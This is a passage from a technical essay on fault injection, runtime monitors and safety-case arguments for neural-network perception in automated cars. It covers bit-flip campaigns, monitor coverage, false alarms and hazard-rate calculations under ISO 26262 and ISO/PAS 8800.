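Phase 1 catches almost all the wrong answers but misses five out of six dangerous faults. The paper's abstract gives 1.4% as the share of critical faults that are hard to detect, but in the results this is roughly the share of wrong answers that phase 1 misses. Phase 1 misses a much larger share of faults than of wrong answers because a flip in the top exponent bit causes wrong answers on nearly every image, while a hard-to-detect fault causes very few. The published figures imply about 1,600 wrong answers in 2,000 images for each easy-to-detect fault and about five for each hard-to-detect one.

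Range limiting targets the same huge values as phase 1. If it removed all the failures that phase 1 catches, only 1.47% of wrong answers would remain. With 21 test images, phase 2 catches 1.14 of those 1.47 percentage points, or about 78%. A detector with a score of 99.67% would then miss roughly one in five of the remaining wrong answers, almost exactly as in the worked example.

In a car, tracking software can compensate for a single bad frame but not for a long series of them. CIFAR-10 consists of unrelated pictures, so the test can't show whether a hard-to-detect fault would cause a single bad frame or a long series.

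The added computation depends on the number of test images. Phase 2 starts on about 5.5% of ordinary inferences, so 21 images add about 116% to the average computation and five add about 28%. The test images also cause a delay. If one inference takes 60 milliseconds, 21 take about 1.3 seconds. Of the runs with an injected fault, Phase 1 stopped 2.15% correctly and 1.04% even though the answer was right, so about one stop in three was unnecessary. All of these results are for weight faults in one network, and Turco and colleagues are still developing a version for networks with lower-precision numbers.

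### A monitor with explicit safety rules

Yang and Wang built a different kind of monitor, called FAME. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a small program that checks the network's output while the car drives. In the test, the network was the object detector YOLOv4, and any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres had to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the processor time that YOLOv4 used.

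In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed silently 31 times and FAME caught 29 of them (93.5%). With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 79% to 99%. The result also somewhat overstates how well the monitor works, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks.

In both missed cases, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so it did not apply in either case. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that forbids labelling a true pedestrian as a statue. The true label is available in a simulator, but on the road the monitor would need another source of information, such as a second sensor.

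None of these failures came from hardware faults, so the 93.5% figure does not measure how many failures from bit flips FAME would catch. The two misses are a reason for caution. Geissler and colleagues found that weight faults tended to make classifiers label other objects as cars. If the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as a car from the first frame, FAME's rule would not detect the error.

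### Shared causes

The calculation so far assumes that the monitor itself is working. Some events disable or mislead both channels at once.

| Shared part | How both channels can fail | A common remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage drop stops both computers | Separate supplies |
| Clock | A stopped clock also stops the monitor's time limit | A watchdog timer with its own clock |
| Memory | A defective program overwrites the weights and the monitor's limits | Separate or write-protected memory |
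| Camera | Glare hides a pedestrian from both channels | A different type of sensor |

If 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, the monitor's coverage cannot exceed 99%. Fault-injection campaigns that corrupt only the network cannot reveal this limit, because the monitor keeps working in every run.

Monitors often take the same inputs as the network they check. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one such monitor, which is itself a learned program. Sharing inputs makes the monitor easy to add, but a dirty lens could cause errors in both the monitor and the network. Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor its own laser scanner to avoid this problem, but its coverage still depended on the network. Separate sensors remove one shared cause of failure, but some situations can remain difficult for both channels.

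A monitor can also pass information to other monitors further along the chain. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* notes that existing monitors for planning software, such as Mobileye's rules for safe distances, rely on the perception system's output. If the perception network misses a car, the planned path may satisfy every rule and still lead to a collision. The paper adds a perception monitor that checks the sensors and whether their data is plausible. If a value is doubtful, the planning monitor can assume the worst case.

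An attacker who can manipulate the monitor's inputs is a separate problem. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* notes that the guarantees it reviewed assume the monitor's errors are either zero or random. As with deliberately chosen bit flips, a low average error rate gives little protection against an attacker.

### Reaction time and false alarms

A monitor can detect a failure correctly but too late to prevent a hazard. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the resulting hazard if nothing intervenes. Detection and reaction together must take less time than this.

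Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after ten suspicious frames in a row, which takes half a second at 20 frames a second. If the backup takes another second to start, it takes over 1.5 seconds after the first suspicious frame. In Zhao and colleagues' openpilot simulations, faults chosen to cause unwanted acceleration led to a hazard after 4.7 seconds on average, which would usually leave enough time for the backup to start, but faults chosen to steer the car to the right took only 1.3 seconds, which usually would not. A component campaign that records only whether the monitor raised an alarm would count both types of fault as caught.

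Raising the alarm after the first suspicious frame would be faster but would produce more false alarms. *Safe Perception* (2022) describes this trade-off as a general challenge for perception monitors, which must catch every object the primary channel missed while almost never raising a false alarm. A false alarm can cause a rear-end collision by triggering emergency braking on a clear motorway, so the safety calculation should include false alarms too.

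Suppose a car's neural network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. The car then brakes needlessly 100 times for every real failure. Even with perfect coverage, the monitor does more harm than good if more than one in 100 of these false alarms causes an accident as serious as the one the monitor prevents.

FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of drives, or about one false alarm every two weeks for a car making two trips a day. The monitor tested by Terrosi and colleagues raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, which at ten steps a second averages one every 10 to 25 seconds. The alarms may have come in clusters, but no passenger would accept this rate. The study left out accidents caused by false alarms, so its coverage figures are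 for a monitor too sensitive for real use. A less sensitive one would probably prevent fewer crashes.

### Injecting faults into the monitor

Popov and Strigini simplify their model by assuming that injected faults never affect the checker. In a real system, faults can also break the monitor, and this may go unnoticed until the network fails. Suppose monitors fail silently at 1,000 FIT and nobody tests them during 10,000 hours of driving. By the end, 1% of the cars have a failed monitor, and the average over the whole period is 0.5%. If a working monitor misses 1% of network failures, failed monitors raise the average miss rate to about 1.5%. With a self-test at the start of every one-hour trip, they would add less than one in a million to the miss rate, provided the self-test finds the fault.

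Engineers therefore need to inject faults into the monitor as well, and check whether it stays silent, raises false alarms or reports that it is broken. Suppliers to car makers already do this for conventional software. *Efficient fault injection methods for safety software testing based on virtual prototypes* describes a method for testing the monitoring software of an engine controller on a simulated chip. This software checks that the controller's hardware is working properly, which is the third level of monitoring in the car industry's E-Gas concept.

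### Testing the whole reaction in co-simulation

Testing the monitor alone leaves out the processors, the communication network and the backup. Munaro (2022), in *Early Assessment of System-Level Safety Mechanisms through Co-Simulation-based Fault Injection*, gives the example of a system that keeps copies of a program on several processors, so that if one processor fails, a copy on another takes over. Engineers usually assess these mechanisms with analytical methods such as FMEA, which lists how each part can fail and with what effect, or Leveson's STPA. Munaro argues that these methods treat time too coarsely to show whether the copy takes over within the fault-tolerant time interval.

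His alternative is co-simulation, which connects separate models of the software, electronics and vehicle and runs them together. Engineers can then remove a processor or make it send wrong values, and follow the effects through the system. In a conference paper with the same title, Munaro and Muntean (2022) explain that their framework accounts for which program runs on which processor and how the parts communicate, so it can reveal problems such as the instability that might occur if control switched back and forth between the main system and the backup. The models exchange data through a standard interface, so suppliers can provide them without disclosing their designs. Munaro and Muntean tested the framework on one industry-oriented example and report that the results indicate that it is valid and has low overhead.

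In such a test of a neural network and its monitor, engineers would replay the wrong outputs found in the component campaign, with range limiting and the other protections switched on, and count how many lead to a hazard despite the monitor and the backup. This measures the conditional miss rate directly, including late reactions. To cover shared causes, they would also have to inject faults that affect both channels, such as a loss of power, and weight each type of fault by how often it occurs.

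The work has to be repeated whenever the network changes. Munaro is working on generating the models automatically from development files, so that the simulation can run with every new software version. This would make the repetition practical, but the simulation has to include the retrained network itself or an up-to-date record of its wrong outputs, not just a timing model of the network.

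## How component results can enter a safety case

Even a perfect bit-flip campaign covers only harm that begins with a hardware fault. The sixth premise of the inference is that every other cause of harm has its own argument. A safety case therefore has to combine the campaign's coverage percentage with evidence about training, specification and behaviour on the road. Several standards each address part of this work.

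### Failures on healthy hardware

A functional insufficiency is a limitation of the design or training that causes wrong behaviour even though nothing has broken. For example, a network trained on few snowy scenes may overlook a pedestrian in a snowstorm, even if every bit in its memory is correct. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for such cases, directs developers to look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.

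ISO 26262 doesn't cover these cases, because it deals with departures from the specification. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of potholes. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down on a bad road surface, driving over potholes at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no safety requirement for it.

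A network can be hazardous even when ISO 26262 sets no integrity level for it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes perception software that judges whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. If it wrongly approves a road, the driver lets go of the wheel where the car still needs steering by hand. ISO 26262 derives the integrity level from how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. Because the driver remains responsible for this car, the analysis put the function below ASIL A, the lowest integrity level, so it needs only ordinary quality management.

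A second analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same wrong approval could lead to severe injuries, and listed a weakness left by training as a possible cause. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm assumed that the remaining risk was too high without measuring it, so their example shows that such a gap can exist but not how large it is.

Evidence on functional insufficiencies comes mainly from testing the intact network on images or drives that represent real use. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, have little confidence in such results as evidence for a safety argument, because a test set may be biased or lack critical scenarios. Their method adds images likely to expose defects. Scores fell for both networks they tried it on, a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector. The lower scores help developers find weaknesses,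 but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the added images were chosen for their difficulty.

### Fault injection and assumptions of use in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection at three stages of development, and more strongly at higher integrity levels. In hardware development, engineers inject faults to check that a circuit's safety mechanisms are complete and work correctly. In software development, they corrupt variables or processor registers, or alter the code, and watch how the program reacts. During system integration, they inject faults into the assembled electronics and software to test whether the safety mechanisms catch failures and react in time.

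The main purpose of all three stages is to test how the product handles faults. A campaign that counts how many flips an unprotected network survives has a different purpose, so its result can contribute to an estimate of the hazard rate but can't replace any of these tests.

Suppliers often develop a chip or a program before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262 allows this and calls the product a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes safety requirements and conditions, develops and tests the element against them, and passes them on as assumptions of use. The carmaker must then show that each assumption holds in the vehicle. If an assumption doesn't hold, somebody has to change the vehicle or the element, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

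The supplier of a lane-detection network might assume, for example, that the computer's memory corrects single-bit errors, that the network receives 20 images a second and that a backup takes over within half a second if the output stops. The integrator can check all of these. If the supplier instead assumes that the system detects every wrong output of the network, the integrator has to provide that detection and may have no means of doing so. The supplier's coverage figure is then of little use, however carefully the supplier measured it.

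### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, covers undesired vehicle behaviour that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains what ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 each cover. ISO 26262 applies to the complete vehicle function, to the parts without AI and to conventional components inside the AI system, such as a program that prepares camera images. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a unit and to the trained model in it. For functions with complex sensors, such as cameras or radar, developers also need ISO 21448.

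A flipped bit in a weight changes the trained model, but the fault occurs in ordinary memory hardware. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the specification's requirements, which refer developers to ISO 26262 for random hardware faults. Calculating the hazard rate therefore requires both the hardware team and the AI team. The hardware team can supply the fault rate and the effect of error correction, and the AI team can find out how a corrupted weight affects the output.

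Several other requirements that Hawkins lists apply to fault-injection campaigns on components. Developers must test AI components alone where they can, test them again in the integrated AI system, and validate the safety requirements in the surrounding system. They must also identify differences between the development computer and the target computer and evaluate how those differences affect safety. If the AI system misses a requirement, or meets it for only part of its possible inputs, they must tell the developers of the surrounding system. The ISO specification also has sections on re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically and on repeating validation and approval after retraining.

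Outside the car industry, many developers work from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report on using AI alongside that standard. It describes methods but sets no requirements. It includes sections on fault models and on evaluating vulnerability to random hardware failures. It also warns that a model that keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour its developers tested.

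A planned technical specification, TS 22440, will add requirements because, according to the British standards body BSI, the existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used with the applicable functional-safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains application examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its content may still change.

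### Fault injection on a battery-charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied this division of work to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from the battery's voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment.

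The proposed design adds a conventional monitor that reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. Developers can then place the strictest safety requirements on the monitor and build it under ISO 26262, while developing the network under ISO/PAS 8800. Skoglund and colleagues point out that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements remain with the network.

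In the experiment, the researchers corrupted the network's input data but not its weights or hardware. Each input was a 64-bit floating-point number scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers held one bit at 0 or 1 for a complete discharge of the battery and compared the network's estimates with those from the uncorrupted data. They tested both values for 62 bits of each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 faults. They left out the first two bits because faults there could produce numbers large enough to stop the program.

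Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors in the estimate, and faults in the temperature input caused the smallest, even though the temperature readings changed most when bits were held at 0. The researchers suggest that the network gives its inputs different weight, so an engineer can't judge the danger from the size of the input error alone.

The effect also depended on the battery's charge. With one exponent bit of the voltage held at 1, the errors appeared only below about 44% charge, because above that level the bit was already 1. A test that started with a full battery and stopped at half charge would have missed this fault.

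A range check can detect some of these faults but not others. If the scaled voltage is 0.4, holding that bit at 1 multiplies it by four, to 1.6, which is outside the permitted range, so the check catches it. If the scaled voltage is 0.9, holding the bit at 0 divides it by four, to 0.225, which is a possible reading. To detect this error, a monitor would need another sensor, a record of earlier readings or a model of how the battery behaves.

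These results can't yet support a numerical safety claim. The researchers measured the size of the errors but not their direction, and the most severe hazard arises only if the estimate is too low. They also set no limit above which an error would be dangerous. The data came from discharging batteries, but overcharging happens during charging. The monitor still has to be tested, including with voltage and temperature sensor faults, because both the network and the monitor rely on those sensors.

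The experiment does support a more modest conclusion, which Skoglund and colleagues also draw. A single stuck bit in the input can make the charge estimate badly wrong, so the system needs a way to detect such errors. In a safety case, this is a reason to add a safety requirement, but later tests have to show that the finished design meets it. Skoglund and colleagues choose those tests from the system-level methods in ISO 26262, which include fault injection for mechanisms that compare redundant inputs or check sensors against each other.

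### The case for component evidence

Supporters of component evidence argue that it is legitimate once the integrator shows that the component's assumptions hold. Hawkins, of the University of York, who helped develop AMLAS, uses a network that detects stop signs to show how to derive a component's target from the vehicle.

The vehicle's safety analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider how many images the car records of each sign, how many detections its decision software needs and how far away the car must start braking. From this they derive the requirement that the network correctly detect and locate a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. Two further requirements limit false detections and cap the position error at 1.2 metres. Finally, the developers translate all three requirements into a minimum score on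 a standard measure for object detectors.

A fault-injection campaign could use the same requirement as its criterion. It would then count a corrupted weight as critical only if it reduced detections to below 95% of images, rather than whenever it changed a label. This would connect the campaign's results to the braking distance. Hawkins does not do this, because his example covers functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work deals with hardware failures.

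The 95% requirement also shows how such a translation can go wrong. At 15 m/s and 20 images a second, a car takes about 107 images over the last 80 metres before a stop sign. If the network misses five scattered images, the decision software still has plenty of detections. But a network also meets the requirement if it detects 19 of every 20 signs in all their images and the other sign in none, and the car would then drive past one stop sign in 20. The engineers would have to limit the number of consecutive misses as well.

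The component's developers can also pass on limits they find in testing. Hawkins reports that, in tests with artificial haze, the chosen network kept its required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. If the car can measure fog, the integrator can turn this limit into a condition of use, for example by making the car slow down or hand over control in thicker fog.

### Two objections

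Werling and colleagues doubt that the targets for components exist. Their framework supported the development and approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. They write that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into performance targets for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown for Level 3 and above, but they find it vague about how to do it.

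The problem is much smaller when a driver supervises the car. A simple limit on steering force can prevent extreme movements without any AI, and the driver can correct moderate ones. Developers can then measure the remaining failures in road tests. In a Level 3 car, nobody is ready to correct the steering immediately, so the sensors and networks must meet far stricter targets. Road tests alone would take too many years to confirm that they do.

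Werling and colleagues nevertheless use component evidence. They measure the uncertainty in each component and then simulate how the components behave together in hazardous scenarios. In a simplified example, three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is about

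(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete system without examining its components would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. The component data reduce the work a hundredfold, but only if failures are assumed to be independent. If one encounter in 10,000 defeats two sensors at once, the true failure probability is about ten times the estimate.

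This objection adds a condition to the supporters' position but doesn't refute it. A component figure is useful when a tested model connects it to the vehicle's risk, and ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply that model. The difficulty is greater for perception errors than for bit flips. Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 26262 struggles with components whose performance is uncertain, but they make an exception for random hardware failures, which the standard handles as probabilities.

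A more basic objection, from Khlaaf (2023) in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, is that hardware safety methods assume parts with known functions that fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and recur until someone changes it. Khlaaf argues that trained models have the same problem, and that their size and non-deterministic behaviour make it worse. Methods that examine one part at a time also miss failures that arise only from the whole system.

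This objection is sound for mistakes that a network makes without a hardware fault. Neither a bit-flip campaign nor a failure-rate handbook can estimate how often a network overlooks pedestrians in snow. But a particle strike in the weight memory is a random hardware failure, whatever the memory stores. Non-determinism is also rarely a problem for image networks.

Training affects the consequences of the strike, so engineers have to measure them again for each version of the network. A safety case can cover both kinds of failure as long as nobody uses evidence about one as evidence about the other.

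### The hazard rate from hardware faults

To use a campaign's result, engineers can divide the hardware faults into classes and add up their contributions:

hazard rate = Σ λᵢ × *u*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

For each class *i*, λᵢ is the fault rate and *u*ᵢ is the share of faults that the hardware's own protection does not catch. *k*ᵢ is the share of these uncaught faults that cause a critical output, and *h*ᵢ is the chance that a critical output causes a hazard. The component campaign supplies only *k*ᵢ.

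Suppose, with invented figures, that faults strike a weight memory at 1,000 FIT, error correction misses 1% of them, and 2% of the missed faults produce a critical output. If the engineers know nothing about the rest of the car, they can set *h* to 1, as if every critical output caused a hazard:

1,000 FIT × 1% × 2% × 1 = 0.2 FIT

If the campaign's fault model understates the share of critical outputs by a factor of 8.66, as single bit flips did for one network on a GPU, the result is about 1.7 FIT. Both figures are below the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. But that limit applies to the complete function, so it must also cover failures in the sensors, steering electronics and other hardware.

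The 2% must also come from faults that error correction does not remove. Error correction removes single flips, so the campaign should measure *k* with several flips in one memory word. If that raises *k* to 4%, the hazard rate doubles to 0.4 FIT.

A class with a low fault rate can dominate the sum if it has no protection. If faults occur in the computing circuits at 100 FIT, none are detected, and 5% cause a critical output, they contribute 5 FIT, 25 times as much as the memory. The factor of 8.66 came from faults injected into the results of GPU instructions, so it suits this class better. Applying it raises the contribution to 43 FIT, far above the limit. If the designers duplicate the circuits and compare the results, and the comparison detects 99% of the faults, the contribution falls to 0.43 FIT.

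Such a correction factor only tests how sensitive the result is. The true factor for another chip and network may be larger. It may also be smaller than 1, since software injection overstated the effect of faults when compared with circuit-level simulation of a different accelerator. If the claim holds only without the correction, the engineers need better data on their chip before they can rely on the claim.

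### When the result is an upper bound

Setting *h* to 1 looks like the most cautious choice possible. But it is cautious only about outputs that the campaign counted as critical. The formula leaves out hazards caused by outputs that the campaign tolerated. For one class of faults, the complete expression is

hazard rate = λ × *u* × [*k* × *h* + (1 − *k*) × *m*]

where *m* is the chance that a fault with only tolerated outputs causes a hazard. The simple product is an upper bound if *m* is zero, which means that the campaign's criterion catches every hazardous output.

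In the memory example, 10 FIT of faults get past error correction. Of these, 0.2 FIT count as critical in the fault-injection campaign and the other 9.8 FIT as tolerable. If 5% of the tolerable faults cause a hazard, they add 0.49 FIT, more than twice the supposed upper bound of 0.2 FIT.

Late outputs and small persistent errors can both cause this, because they don't count as failures in a fault-injection campaign that checks single images without a deadline. Engineers also have to count a crash as critical, unless they have shown separately that the car can handle it.

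Tests can easily miss rare errors from a persistent fault. Suppose a corrupted weight causes a critical output on one image in 1,000. A test with a single image will usually count the fault as tolerated, but at 20 images a second, the fault will cause a critical output every 50 seconds on average. For stored weights, *k* therefore has to be the share of faults that cause at least one critical output while they last, rather than the share of wrong answers across all test images.

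Engineers can put an upper limit on *m* with fairly few system tests, though testing can't prove that it is zero. They pick faults at random from those that the component campaign tolerated, and run the complete system through a closed-loop test drive with each one. If 30 drives produce no hazard, the rule for zero failures gives an upper limit for *m* of about 10% at 95% confidence. The tolerated faults in the memory example then contribute at most about 1 FIT. So few drives are enough because error correction has already reduced the rate of these faults a hundredfold. The drives must be long enough for the effects of a persistent fault to develop, and they must represent the car's operating conditions.

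Even when complete, this sum includes only hazards that start with a hardware fault. Werling and colleagues give one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate for a system with an attentive driver. That is a million FIT, or five million times the 0.2 FIT in the memory example. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the driver would correct most lane-keeping failures before they caused harm. But making this system's memory ten times more reliable would not noticeably change how often the car drifts out of its lane.

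### A sample claim

A safety case has to present this reasoning so that others can check it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers connect each claim to its evidence through an explicit argument and add side claims that justify the steps in the reasoning. They also list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

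For the invented computer above, with error-correcting memory and duplicated circuits, a claim might read:

*While the car drives on motorways at up to 110 km/h with release 12 of the lane network, random hardware faults in the weight memory and computing circuits cause it to leave its lane at a rate below 3 FIT.*

As a precaution, the calculation applies the factor of 8.66 to both classes. The memory contributes 1.73 FIT and the circuits 0.43 FIT, about 2.2 FIT together. Uncaught faults that were tolerated in the campaign account for about another 8.8 FIT. If 40 closed-loop drives with such faults produce no lane departure, at most about 7.5% of these faults are hazardous, which adds at most about 0.7 FIT. The total is about 2.8 FIT, just below the claimed limit.

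| Assumption | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults strike the memory at no more than 1,000 FIT and the circuits at no more than 100 FIT | Radiation tests of this chip, adjusted for altitude and temperature | Field data with a higher rate |
| The hardware catches 99% of faults in each class | Fault injection at circuit level, including several flips in one memory word | A shared clock fault that corrupts both duplicated circuits in the same way |
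| At most 2% of uncaught memory faults and 5% of uncaught circuit faults give a critical output, before the correction by 8.66 | A campaign on the compiled network, with the upper ends of the confidence intervals as the two shares | A beam test of this chip that requires a larger correction, or new weights |
| At most 7.5% of the tolerated faults cause a lane departure | 40 closed-loop drives with randomly drawn tolerated faults, each as long as a typical trip | A lane departure in any of these drives, or signs that the simulator hides such departures |
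| The car uses the function only in the tested conditions | Tests of the software that switches the function off elsewhere | Records of the function running at 130 km/h or on a country road |

The claim does not rely on a monitor. If the total were too high, the developers could include one, but they would then have to measure its miss rate for this network.

The claim also covers only one hazard and two classes of hardware. The safety case needs separate claims for collisions with vehicles ahead, for faults in the camera, power supply and steering electronics, and for lane departures that happen when all the hardware works. Evidence for the last claim would come from road tests and simulated drives with no faults injected into the network, including in conditions such as worn lane markings and low sun.

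Some of the evidence can be reused after an update. If the developers replace release 12 with a retrained release 13 on the same chip, the fault rates and the results for the hardware protection still apply. The shares of critical outputs and the results of the 40 drives do not, so the developers must repeat the campaign and the drives before making the same claim for release 13.
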